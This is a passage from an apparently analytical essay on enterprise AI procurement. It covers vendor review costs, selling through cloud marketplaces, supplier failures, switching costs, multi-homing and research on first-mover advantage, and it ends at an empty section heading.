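A review takes staff time, adds legal fees and delays the purchase, and much of this burden doesn't depend on the size of the contract. Suppose a full review costs a bank $60,000, while adding AI to an existing contract needs only a $5,000 amendment.

| Value of the contract | Added by a full review | Added by an amendment |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 60% | 5% |
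| $1 million | 6% | 0.5% |
| $5 million | 1.2% | 0.1% |

If an incumbent charges $100,000 for its tool, a start-up with an equally good one can charge no more than $45,000, because the bank has to spend an extra $55,000 on the review. On a $5 million contract, a 1.1% discount would offset that expense. This especially disadvantages new AI companies, because buyers like to start with a small purchase when a product is unfamiliar, and the review costs most relative to the price of a small purchase. A free trial doesn't avoid the review if the tool needs real loan agreements, since the bank may have to finish the security review before it can hand them over.

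The 2023 guidance lets banks spend less on checking low-risk suppliers, so in principle the cost shouldn't be fixed. In practice, the trade groups say, some examiners treat the guidance as a checklist, and banks feel they must check minor suppliers as thoroughly as critical ones. They blame this on the examiners' incentives, because an examiner who demands too much paperwork faces almost no consequences, while one who misses a serious risk may damage their career. The manager who fears blame for choosing a start-up faces a similar imbalance. Still, a small contract can carry a high risk. A $100,000 tool that reads every loan agreement could leak as much as a system that costs 50 times more.

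Many banks also repeat one another's work. Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* (2026) describes banks asking the same suppliers for similar information and repeatedly reviewing the same controls. A plan from the summer of 2026 would let a supplier earn one certificate that many banks could use. Its term sheet, *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), calls the certificate a "green light to consider" a supplier. Participation would be voluntary, and each bank would still check whether the product suited its own needs. If the certificate replaced two-thirds of the $60,000 review, the start-up in the example could charge up to $85,000 instead of $45,000. The plan would reduce the incumbent's advantage more than any change in how banks weigh a supplier's age.

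### Borrowing an approved supplier's status

A new model company can avoid part of the review by selling through a company that the buyer has already approved. For example, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service received FedRAMP authorisation at the highest level in 2024, so US government agencies could use OpenAI's models inside Microsoft's government cloud even though OpenAI had no authorisation of its own. Resellers provide a similar route. Carahsoft holds purchasing contracts with US agencies and sells other technology companies' products through them.

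The buyer can rely on a contract it has already negotiated and, if the cloud company also runs the model, keep its files within systems that its security staff have examined. In the $100,000 example, a marketplace that cut the cost of the review from $60,000 to $15,000 would save the start-up's customer $45,000. This helps to explain why suppliers are willing to share their revenue with a cloud company in return for access to its customers.

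Buyers still have to do some of the checks. A cloud company's approval doesn't show how well another firm's model reads loan agreements, or whether that firm will exist in three years. European firms also have to find out which subcontractors the supplier uses if the product supports an important function. In the United States, the trade groups complain that regulators haven't made clear how far down the chain of subcontractors a bank's responsibility extends. A marketplace also lists many products that its owner didn't make, and a buyer who treats the listing as a full endorsement has skipped the review.

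This route weakens the advantage that formal checks give first movers. A late entrant can sell through Amazon or Microsoft from its first day if one of them agrees to carry it. The advantage then goes to the cloud companies, which were established suppliers before generative AI existed. Even a leading lab such as Anthropic depends heavily on their marketplaces.

### Suppliers that failed

Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted software development, would have looked safe to a reviewer who relied on its name. It was nearly a decade old, had raised more than $450 million, and counted Microsoft among its investors. It entered insolvency proceedings in May 2025, after a lender had seized about $37 million from its accounts and its sales had turned out to be roughly a quarter of what it had told investors. The review's financial health check could have caught this if the buyer had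 insisted on recent audited accounts. Microsoft's investment was poor evidence of safety because an investor can afford to lose money on some investments, while a customer may have built its business on the product. A customer with its own copy of its software and data could at least have taken them to another developer.

The chatbot company Character.AI was even better known, and investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company announced that user data will move with the service, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

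Character.AI served mainly consumers, who don't negotiate their contracts. A bank can require a supplier to delete the bank's files when the contract ends, but this may not help if the contract continues under a new owner. American bankruptcy courts can often transfer a contract to a buyer even when its wording forbids this. The bank therefore needs the right to remove its data during a sale, and it should test beforehand whether it can do so quickly. Choosing a well-known supplier doesn't remove this risk, and a failed supplier with many users may be worth more to a buyer because of those users' data.

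These two cases show that the checks on finances and exit plans serve a practical purpose. They are also a reason not to skip either check because of a company's fame or its investors. They don't show that new suppliers are generally unsafe, since the failures are what made them well known.

### The Pentagon's decision on Anthropic

A supplier that passes every ordinary check can still lose a customer because of a formal decision. Nolan recounts that in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In the same dispute, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts and tell its contractors not to use that supplier as a subcontractor.

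In August, Anthropic won in a federal district court, which ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. In September, a divided appeals court upheld the designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained that month that the August ruling concerned a parallel designation under a different law, so neither decision directly cancels the other.

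By then Anthropic was one of the best-selling AI suppliers to large companies, but its sales and customer references did not matter because the dispute was about who controls the model and what the buyer may do with it. Most suppliers that run and update their own models can influence them, so the court's reasoning could in principle apply to other labs, though it has been applied to the one that refused the government's terms. An agency that relied on Claude alone would have had to find a replacement quickly, which is a good reason to have an exit plan even when the supplier is large and solvent. The exclusion also helps Anthropic's rivals, whether they entered the market before or after it did.

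### Whether scoring past performance must shut out newcomers

Buyers who reward a good record encourage suppliers to deliver good work, but they may also keep out better newcomers. Governments have disagreed about which effect matters more. American agencies scored their contractors, but for a long time European public buyers mostly couldn't compare bidders on their records, because regulators feared that officials would use past records to favour local incumbents. Butler and colleagues tested the trade-off in a laboratory.

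Participants played suppliers in three successive auctions, each won by the lowest bid. Two suppliers could compete in all three. The winner of each auction then chose whether to deliver high or low quality, and high quality cost more. Before the last auction, a third supplier with lower costs could enter or keep a fixed wage. In some versions of the game, a supplier that delivered high quality was paid a multiple of its bid if it won the next auction. The newcomer had no record, but it could also receive a multiple of its bid, and the researchers varied the size of that multiple.

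A supplier with cost c and multiple m covers its cost if it bids at least c ÷ m. Suppose the established supplier has a cost of 12 and the newcomer has a cost of only 10. If the established supplier has earned a multiple of 1.5, it can bid as little as 8 and still cover its cost.

| Newcomer's multiple | Newcomer's lowest bid | Who can bid lower? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no credit) | 10 | Established supplier |
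| 1.25 | 8 | Neither |
| 1.5 (the same as a good record) | 6.67 | Newcomer |

With no starting score for past performance, the newcomer loses despite its lower price, so it has little reason to enter. In the experiment, scoring past performance this way raised quality but reduced entry. When newcomers started with a positive score, both quality and entry could rise above their levels without scoring. The buyer paid little or nothing extra.

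The researchers hadn't expected the result on price and couldn't explain it. The newcomer took part only in the last auction, so it had no future sales to protect and no financial reason to deliver high quality. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether newcomers will compete than about how well they will perform if they win. All the players could also see the quality each winner delivered, which is often not possible with AI products.

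*Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, by Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, supports the effect on quality with evidence from a large Italian utility. The utility had chosen its suppliers on price alone, then announced that ratings would count too. The share of audited standards that suppliers met then rose from 25% to 90%, and every supplier improved.

A bank could copy the fairer version of the experiment by giving each new AI supplier the average rating of its existing suppliers until the new one has results of its own. The bank would then need to audit what its AI tools do, as the utility audited its suppliers' work.

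## The cost of changing AI supplier

The insurer has now used its claims tool for two years, and a rival supplier has released a cheaper one. Part of premise 4 in the argument for a first-mover advantage is that the early supplier keeps the business anyway. One possible reason is switching costs, which are what the insurer would spend or lose by leaving.

Switching costs differ from trust, because a customer may stay with a supplier it dislikes. If an insurer's claims handlers complain about the tool every week, but replacing it would cost more than the insurer would gain, the insurer will renew the contract reluctantly, as many mainframe owners once did. Renewal figures look the same whether a customer stays because of trust or switching costs, so it helps to ask whether the insurer would choose the same supplier if it had nothing installed. If it would, trust or satisfaction can explain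 the renewal; otherwise, the explanation is probably switching costs or habit.

### What has to be redone

A developer can often switch a program to a different model in minutes. Most of the work is adapting what the company has built around the old model.

| Part of the system | What the company must redo | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts (written instructions to the model) | Rewording, because models respond differently to the same instruction | The description of the task |
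| Tests | Running them again and studying the new model's errors | The test files and their correct answers |
| Connections to company data | Connectors that only the old supplier supports | Cleaned data, access rules, connectors built to a shared standard |
| Agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) | Error handling, and anything that runs on the old supplier's systems | The written procedures they follow |
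| Staff habits | Learning the new product's weaknesses | General skill in using AI |
| Committed spending | Any minimum payment still owed to the old supplier | Commitments to a cloud company that also sells the new model |

Costa argues that most of the effort of putting AI to work goes into data, access rights, security, governance and changing how people work, and only a small part into choosing a model. The paper's breakdown is only illustrative, and Costa works for HCLTech, which sells help with this work. If the claim is roughly right, replacing a model should be much cheaper than installing the first one, but the saving depends on where the company did the rest of the work. An insurer that set up its access rules and monitoring inside Microsoft's platform can keep both when it changes models there, but would have to rebuild them if it left.

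Committed spending can also tie a customer to the cloud company more than to the model's developer. A customer with a commitment to Amazon can replace Claude with an OpenAI model on Bedrock and still count the spending towards that commitment.

Many Anthropic customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic is trying to move large customers to multi-year deals that they can't cancel, with lower prices in return for a minimum spend. These deals are still small compared with its sales. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September, which is less than two and a half months of revenue at the third quarter's rate of sales.

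Staying with a supplier also has costs, because suppliers retire old models. Rijo (2026) notes in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Anthropic's prospectus lists this among the risks. When a model is retired, customers have to revise their prompts and repeat their tests even if they move to the same supplier's next version. Only the extra cost of moving to another supplier is a switching cost, so a retirement date is a good time to compare rivals.

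### When a cheaper rival is worth the move

In a hypothetical case, a customer spends $2 million a year on a model, and a rival charges 30% less. Switching would save $600,000 a year but cost $900,000, so the customer would need 18 months to recover the cost. If it expects the rival's price advantage to last only 12 months, it stays with its current supplier.

A routing layer is software that sits between a company's applications and the models, and can send different requests to different suppliers. If it reduces the cost of switching suppliers to $100,000, the switch pays for itself in two months. The middle row below shows a customer that must spend $500,000 on an upgrade even if it stays, so leaving costs only $400,000 more than staying.

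| Extra cost of moving | Time to pay back | Result if the lead lasts 12 months | Discount needed to break even in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900,000 | 18 months | Loses $300,000 | 45% |
| $400,000 | 8 months | Gains $200,000 | 20% |
| $100,000 | 2 months | Gains $500,000 | 5% |

A routing layer costs money to build and maintain, and it doesn't rewrite prompts. The bottom row therefore applies only to a customer that already keeps prompts and tests for more than one model. Such a customer also gains bargaining power, because its current supplier knows it can leave and may match a rival's price.

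Rapid progress in AI gives customers more reasons to switch suppliers, but less time to recover the cost of switching. Anthropic told investors that its Claude Opus 5.5 model cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer that had left Opus 5 for a rival 30% cheaper would then have paid more per task than one that stayed with Anthropic and moved to Opus 5.5, unless the rival had also cut its price.

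The advertised discount can also overstate the savings. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppliers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and Kimi K3's price per token was roughly half of Sol's. But Kimi K3 used unusually many tokens, so running the same tests on it cost only 29% less. It also produced text at about half Sol's speed.

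Staff habits may add more than software to the cost of switching AI office assistants. Rijo reports that people who use Claude's enterprise version for work other than coding cost their employers less than $75 a month each on average. A 30% discount on $75 saves $22.50 a month. If each person needs four hours, at $60 an hour, to get used to a new assistant, the savings take almost 11 months to cover that cost. A company whose software makes millions of automated requests can save far more and only has to retrain its developers.

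### How experience with one model ties a customer to it

A customer can become tied to a supplier without signing a long contract. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this learning-based lock-in. As a company uses a model, its staff learn where the model fails and how best to adapt it. That knowledge makes further work with the same family of models cheaper, but it is less useful with a rival's models.

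Their theory also covers openness, meaning how much a supplier publishes to help customers adapt its model, from documentation and tools to the model itself. Openness makes the model cheaper to adapt, so customers use it more and learn more about it. But some of the published material also helps customers adapt a rival's model. For example, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. It helps companies connect Claude to their files, but OpenAI and Google also support the standard, so a company can replace Claude more easily by reusing the same connections.

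The theory has two periods. In the first, a customer adapts the only available model. In the second, a rival appears and the customer chooses again. At that point both suppliers charge the same low fee and are as open as they can be, so the customer stays if

k × U ≥ n,

where U is how much it used the first model, k is how much each unit of use reduces the cost of adapting that model again, and n is how open the first supplier was at the start. The left side is the benefit of experience with the old model. The right side is the head start that the first supplier's published material gives the customer with the new one.

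The first supplier chooses its early fee and openness with this in mind. The table uses the paper's formulas and the values from one of its illustrations, where the fee can be 2.5 or 0.5 and openness can be at most 1.5.

| Strength of learning (k) | Early fee | Early openness | Early use | Customer's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Leaves |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Stays |
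| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | Stays |

When learning is weak, keeping the customer would cost the supplier too much, so it publishes everything and charges a high fee while it can. When learning is somewhat stronger, it keeps the fee high and publishes little, to make leaving harder. When learning is stronger still, it charges little and publishes a lot, because heavy early use will tie the customer to it. A cheap, fairly open offer can therefore be a way to keep the customer later.

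Forcing suppliers to be open can discourage early use. In the bottom row, the supplier could not keep the customer under a law requiring full openness, so it would raise its early fee to 2.5. Early use would fall from 5.1 to 3.1, although later use would rise from 12.9 to 14.1 because the rival's model would be easier to adapt.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- There is one customer, one early supplier and one later rival, which always charges the low fee.
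- The two models are equally capable before the customer adapts them.
- Experience with the first model is no help with the second.
- The customer decides how much to invest by looking at its current profit, and ignores how this will affect its later choice.
- Learning is never strong enough to keep a customer if the first supplier publishes everything.

The assumption of equal capability fits the AI market poorly, because new models have often been clearly better at particular tasks. Procurement teams that demand an exit plan also look further ahead than the customer in the theory. In an extension, Xu and colleagues allow some of the customer's experience to carry over to a new supplier, and find that this makes customers harder to keep. If all of it carried over, any early openness would make the customer leave.

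The theory doesn't estimate how strong learning is in practice. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring it by giving teams different amounts of experience with one model, then comparing how much work they need to reach the same quality on new tasks. For now, there are signs that switching is getting easier in some ways and harder in others. Wang and colleagues report that large companies have moved away from fine-tuning (training a model further on their own data) and towards writing prompts and routing tasks to different models. A company can rewrite a prompt for a rival's model, but it usually has to repeat the fine-tuning. But Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, observes that customers are moving beyond plain access to models and buying more of Anthropic's own products. One of these runs a customer's agents on Anthropic's systems, and those agents would be harder to move than a prompt.

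### Customers that buy from several suppliers

Multi-homing, or buying from several competing suppliers at once, has become normal among large AI buyers. In the a16z survey, 81% of companies used or tested at least three model families. Less than a year earlier, the figure was 68%.

The survey also measured regular use, which is a stronger commitment than testing. It found that 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models and 44% used Anthropic's. Those shares add up to 122%, so at least 22% of the companies, or half of Anthropic's customers in the survey, used both. The same calculation for a separate panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies, run by the data firm Yipit, shows that at least 73% of Anthropic's customers also used OpenAI. The often-quoted figure that about 79% of Anthropic's business customers also pay OpenAI appears to come from the corporate card company Ramp. Ramp's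 customers include many small firms and start-ups, so the two calculations are better evidence about large companies.

A company that already pays both OpenAI and Anthropic has signed the contracts and completed the vendor checks, which removes much of the cost of moving work between them. Individual tasks may still be hard to move. For example, an insurer could use OpenAI for customer support and Claude for programming for years without moving either.

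The survey is consistent with this. OpenAI led in the uses that companies adopted first, such as general chatbots and customer support, while Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, where its models had improved quickly since late 2024. So an early supplier may keep its early work and still lose new projects to competitors. Those projects matter a great deal because budgets are growing fast. The surveyed companies expected their average spending on language models to rise from about $7 million to $11.6 million in a year, so about 40% of the new budget would be added spending.

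Many OpenAI customers kept older models that worked well enough, but this is weaker evidence of lock-in than it seems, because satisfied customers may have no reason to pay for a move. Wang and colleagues contrast the 46% of OpenAI's customers that used GPT-5.2 with the 75% of Anthropic's that used Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5. But when the survey appeared, GPT-5.2 had been on sale for less than two months and Sonnet 4.5 for four, so OpenAI's customers had had less time to upgrade.

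Some customers do switch suppliers. Sacra reports that companies often shift work between OpenAI and Anthropic as new releases change which model is best at a task. It also cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Spellbook's engineers work with models every day, so switching was probably easier for them than it would be for an insurer's IT department.

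### Why customers pay more for closed models

The best-known evidence for lock-in comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many suppliers. A 2025 study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models, which customers can use only on their suppliers' terms, accounted for about 80% of the tokens used there. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones, which anyone can download and run. Some users chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored better on standard tests.

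However, OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing one setting, and they receive a single bill, so contracts and vendor checks can't explain much of their behaviour, though prompts and habits might. The 80% also covers all closed models together, so it would be the same if customers switched between closed suppliers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, every week. It is therefore no evidence that any one supplier keeps its customers.

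More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are at most six months old, according to Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*. This suggests that customers are paying for recent improvements. If switching costs explained the price premium, one would expect customers to pay it mainly for older models that they had built their systems around. The figure doesn't rule out lock-in, because a customer can upgrade within one supplier's range more cheaply than it can move to another supplier.

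Executives in the a16z survey also cited quality. Over a third of the companies preferred closed models, citing how fast they improve, a shortage of AI staff and data security. Where closed models cost more overall, executives said their greater capability justified the cost. People tend to defend what they have bought, so these answers are only moderate evidence of why companies choose closed models. But a company that runs an open model itself does have to pay staff to do so, and the price per token excludes that cost.

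Customers may also be paying for capacity and reliability, which standard capability tests don't measure. Taboga notes that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, temporarily had to stop taking new subscribers because demand exceeded what it could serve. Taboga lists switching costs, distribution, product bundles and contractual trust among the things that protect the large American suppliers.

Quality and service probably explain more of the premium than switching costs do. The main evidence against this is the decision by those customers to pass over a cheaper model that scored better, though they may have cared about something the tests missed. Data on new projects alone would give stronger evidence, because new projects have nothing to move. If closed models were just as popular there, switching costs could explain little of the premium.

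### What a retention rate of 900% measures

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, according to Sacra. Companies calculate this measure in slightly different ways, but the usual formula is

this year's revenue from last year's customers ÷ last year's revenue from the same customers.

The rate can exceed 100% because customers may spend more than before, and this extra spending can hide departures. If ten customers each paid $1 million last year, and two have since left while the other eight pay $11.25 million each, revenue from the group has risen from $10 million to $90 million. The rate is 900%, even though a fifth of the customers left. It would also be 900% if half had left and the rest paid $18 million each.

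Customers who can't leave are vulnerable to price rises, but Anthropic's prices have been falling. The company estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. The increase in customers' spending must therefore come from greater use. If a customer's cost per task falls by 40% while its bill grows ninefold, it is buying 15 times as many tasks. In June, before the company published its accounts, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's retention at between 140% and 170%. The difference between that estimate and the later figure mostly reflects how far PitchBook underestimated the growth in customers' spending, rather than a fivefold increase in the difficulty of leaving.

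Gross revenue retention would be a better measure of lock-in, because it ignores increases in customers' spending and so can't exceed 100%. In the example with ten customers, it would be 80%. But a high gross rate could also mean that customers were happy to stay.

Customers' reactions when a supplier falls behind are more informative. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but by 47% in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown largely to Claude models that disappointed users while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, and also mentions a possible seasonal dip. The price cuts explain little of it, since adding back the $600 million would raise third-quarter growth only to about 52%. If Mowshowitz is right, many customers were able to send new work elsewhere. Growth of 47% in three months also shows that few of them moved their existing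 work all at once.

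## What first-mover advantage is and how often it lasts

Switching costs protect whichever supplier a customer already uses. They help the first company in a market only if it wins customers before its rivals do, and premise 4 assumes that it does. Researchers in marketing and strategy have tested that assumption in many industries since the 1970s. Their findings differ widely, partly because they disagree about which companies were first.

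### Which company was first

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, separate four roles that people often confuse:

- An inventor develops patents or important technologies in a new product category.
- The product pioneer is the first firm to develop a working model or sample.
- The market pioneer is the first firm to sell in the category.
- The early market leader has the largest market share during the category's early growth phase.

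In microwave ovens, for example, Golder and Tellis name Raytheon as the product pioneer and Amana as the market pioneer. GE entered 13 years after Amana but led the market when Golder and Tellis wrote. In generative AI, Google's researchers were inventors, while OpenAI was the market pioneer in general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI also led early among the public, but that doesn't show who led among large companies.

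First-mover advantage is the benefit a firm gets from entering a new market early, such as a larger market share, higher profits or a better chance of survival. A first mover can also succeed for other reasons. If the first firm to sell an AI coding tool also has the best engineers, it might have done just as well by entering a year later.

### What helps and hurts a first mover

Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, identified three sources of advantage:

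- Technology leadership: the pioneer learns from experience how to make the product better or more cheaply, or wins the race for a patent.
- Control of scarce resources: the pioneer acquires materials, locations or other inputs before its rivals can.
- Buyers' switching costs.

They later added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. They also came to think that a place in customers' minds may be the most important scarce resource. A pioneer can win that place by selling the first product that works, as in Schmalensee's model.

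A pioneer can lose its lead for several reasons. Followers can copy its product and learn from its mistakes. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, cite research by Edwin Mansfield in which imitators duplicated patented innovations at about 65% of the pioneer's cost and copied 60% of those innovations within four years. Technology or demand can also shift. Docutel made the original automatic teller machines but lost its market position when banks began to need computer systems that could transfer funds electronically. Finally, a pioneer can be slow to change, for example if it delays a better product because it would take sales from the old one.

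### Evidence that pioneers keep a larger share

Much of the evidence for a lasting advantage comes from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies), a database in which companies reported on their own business units. *First-Mover Advantages from Pioneering New Markets* (Robinson, Kalyanaram and Urban, 1994) summarises the average market shares in mature markets.

| Order of entry | Consumer goods (371 businesses) | Industrial goods (1,209 businesses) |
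|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | 29% | 29% |
| Early follower | 17% | 21% |
| Late entrant | 12% | 15% |

Roughly 80% of these businesses had been in their markets for at least 20 years, so the differences had lasted a long time. In industrial markets, pioneers also tended to have larger shares when the product was expensive. Robinson and colleagues suggest that customers rely on known suppliers when a purchase seems risky. This is the most encouraging result for premise 4 in enterprise AI. But order of entry explained only 9% of the variation in share among the industrial businesses, so it is a poor guide to how any one firm will do.

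A second body of evidence covers packaged consumer goods. Urban, Carter and colleagues (1986), in *Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands*, fitted a model to 82 brands in 24 categories, then checked it on 47 brands in 12 others. With advertising and the product's appeal held equal, the second brand to enter got 71% of the pioneer's share. In general, a brand's share relative to the pioneer's was roughly

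1 ÷ √n,

where n is its place in the order of entry. The fourth brand would therefore have half the pioneer's share. In a market with four brands, the estimates give the pioneer about 36% and the others 25%, 21% and 18%. To catch up through advertising alone, the second brand would have to keep spending 3.4 times as much as the pioneer.

### Counting the pioneers that failed

These figures cover firms that survived long enough to enter a database. If pioneers that fail drop out of the sample, the average share of the remaining ones is higher than a firm can expect when it enters first, a problem known as survivor bias.

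Golder and Tellis tried to avoid this problem by using records from when each market was forming. They covered about 500 brands in 50 categories, drawing on 450 articles and 125 books. In 14 of the categories, such as soap and flour, the product was too old for them to identify the pioneer, so their main results cover the other 36.

| | Market pioneers | Early market leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
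| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the category | 11% | 53% |

Survivor bias accounts for about half of the gap between this 10% average and the 29% in PIMS. Seventeen of the 36 pioneers had failed and so had no market share, while the 19 survivors averaged 19%.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how PIMS identified pioneers. PIMS asked someone at each business whether it was "one of the pioneers", and 52% said yes, including some that competed directly with each other. Employees may not know who sold a product decades earlier, and those at a leading firm may like to think theirs was the pioneer. If leading firms wrongly call themselves pioneers, the survey will overstate how often pioneers lead. Outsiders also forget early firms. In 1967 *Financial World* called Howard Johnson's the pioneer in restaurant franchising, but most readers would later have associated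 that description with McDonald's.

Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the market pioneer. In categories that began after the Second World War, which are the better guide to a modern market, the gap was only five years, and the median pioneer led for five years. Pioneers failed more often in durable goods (67%) than in non-durable goods (28%). Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods.

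### Replies to Golder and Tellis

Robinson and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier studies, argue that a firm should count as a market's first entrant only if it competes on a serious scale. Golder and Tellis name Trommer's Red Letter as the first light beer, but a small Brooklyn brewer sold it for only about six weeks. Robinson and colleagues count Miller Lite, which arrived 14 years later, as the first instead. They also treat plain-paper copiers as a separate market from earlier machines that needed coated paper, which makes Xerox a pioneer instead of a follower. Lieberman and Montgomery agree about Xerox. Eight such changes raise the number of pioneers that still led their markets from 4 of 36 (11%) to 12 (33%).

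The Xerox change is reasonable because plain-paper copies were so much cheaper and better that offices found many new uses for them. But Robinson and colleagues draw market boundaries after customers have accepted a product, when everyone already knows which firm succeeded. Golder and Tellis had warned that if categories are defined narrowly enough, each category's leader becomes its pioneer and the theory can't be wrong. Even on the more generous count, two-thirds of pioneers had lost the lead.

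The comparison with early leaders is weak for a different reason. A firm that leads a growing market has already succeeded, so its later record will look better than that of all pioneers, including those that failed early. Golder and Tellis don't report how often ordinary followers failed, so although their study is good evidence that pioneers often lose, it is poor evidence that a firm would do better by waiting.

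Robinson and colleagues compare pioneers with later entrants more directly, and the results vary by industry. Pioneers survived at least as long as later entrants in pharmaceuticals and packaged goods, while order of entry made no difference to survival in 39 chemical industries. Later entrants survived longer in medical imaging equipment. Medical imaging is probably the most like enterprise AI of these industries, because its products are technical and change quickly.

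Golder and Tellis also acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of entering first from those of price, advertising and good management, and that they measured market share, not profit. A pioneer that left the market may still have made money. Most of the categories they studied are consumer products, so their failure rate isn't a forecast for AI suppliers.

### Profit over the long run

Pioneering is usually expensive at first. Robinson and colleagues report that new businesses in the PIMS database tended to lose money in their first four years, with losses averaging 40% of sales for pioneers and 13% for early followers. In the next four years, pioneers earned 11% of sales and early followers earned 6%.

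William Boulding and Markus Christen used the same database in 2003 to study a longer period. Lieberman and Montgomery report that Boulding and Christen found pioneers had a profit advantage for about 12 to 14 years and a disadvantage after that. The pioneers kept their larger market shares, but their costs were higher. Simple averages for mature businesses still favour pioneers, but Boulding and Christen allowed for the possibility that stronger firms choose to enter early, so their result is better evidence of the effect of entering first. It still relies on surviving firms' own accounts of whether they were pioneers.

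Whether studies find a first-mover advantage also depends on what they measure. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 1997 analysis by Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon, who found that studies were far more likely to report an advantage if they measured market share. When they excluded those studies and some with other questionable designs, they found no evidence of an advantage. Lieberman himself now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", though he still thinks start-ups have little choice but to pioneer a market or a niche.

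### The pace of technology and demand

If the average effect is uncertain, it may be more useful to ask when a lead lasts. Suarez and Lanzolla (2007) argue in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory* that this depends on how fast the technology and the market change. Lieberman and Montgomery describe an earlier version of this framework, with an example of each case.

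| | Market changes slowly | Market changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Technology changes slowly | A lasting lead is possible (Scotch tape) | A lasting lead is possible if the pioneer can serve new kinds of customer (sewing machines) |
| Technology changes quickly | Even a short lead is unlikely (digital cameras) | A short lead is possible, a lasting one unlikely (personal computers) |

Rapid growth in demand can help a pioneer that has enough factories, staff and distribution to meet it. Rapid technological change is more dangerous because rivals don't need to copy the pioneer's product if they can sell a better one. The danger is greatest when buyers agree on what makes a product better. If they want different things, a pioneer can keep the customers its product suits best.

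The examples illustrate the framework but don't test it, and "quickly" has no exact definition. A 2016 study of European mobile networks offers the framework some support. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the pioneers of second-generation (2G) networks had advantages in market share and profit, which disappeared when 3G arrived.

Rivals have also become quicker to follow pioneers into new markets. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major innovations in which the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986. They also discuss research that found pioneers gain less market share when rivals enter sooner.

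### What could protect an early lead in AI

*Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2024) applies a theory by the economist David Teece to generative AI. The theory concerns whether an innovator can stop others from using its knowledge, and who controls the complementary assets, meaning the other things a firm needs to turn that knowledge into a product.

AI companies probably can't protect their knowledge for long. Patents do little to stop imitation, and engineers take what they know to new employers. Companies can keep a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) secret, but weights can leak. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's Llama model online about a week after Meta began taking requests for access. By the end of that year, 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were based on Llama or its direct descendants. But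 the leak didn't stop customers from adopting closed models, which suggests that their suppliers had more to offer than secret knowledge.

Azoulay and colleagues list six complementary assets that could protect the leading firms. Their list is the basis for the right-hand column on who benefits.

| Asset | Firms it is likely to favour |
|---|---|
| Computing power for training | Rich firms and cloud companies |
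| Systems for running models and reaching users | Cloud companies and owners of widely used software |
| Safety and governance | Firms with specialist staff and experience of regulators |
| Benchmarks (standard tests of models) | Firms that help to design the tests |
| Training data that isn't public | Firms that own data or can afford licences |
| Feedback from users that improves the model | Firms with many users, often early entrants |

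User feedback is the asset most closely tied to being early, since money or an existing business can provide most of the others. Azoulay and colleagues think it is too soon to say how much feedback matters. They predict that a few firms will dominate the supply of models, and that these will probably come from today's "incumbents", meaning the industry's large firms rather than a particular customer's suppliers. This is a weaker claim than premise 4, because a market can have only a few strong suppliers without the first mover leading it. They also allow that the decisive assets may not have appeared yet, in which case the winners could be companies that didn't exist in 2024.

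The growth of open models is some evidence against that prediction. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), open models have multiplied faster than closed ones since 2023, and so have the organisations that make them. The number of models is a poor measure of competition, though, because many of them may have few users.

### What to expect when both change quickly

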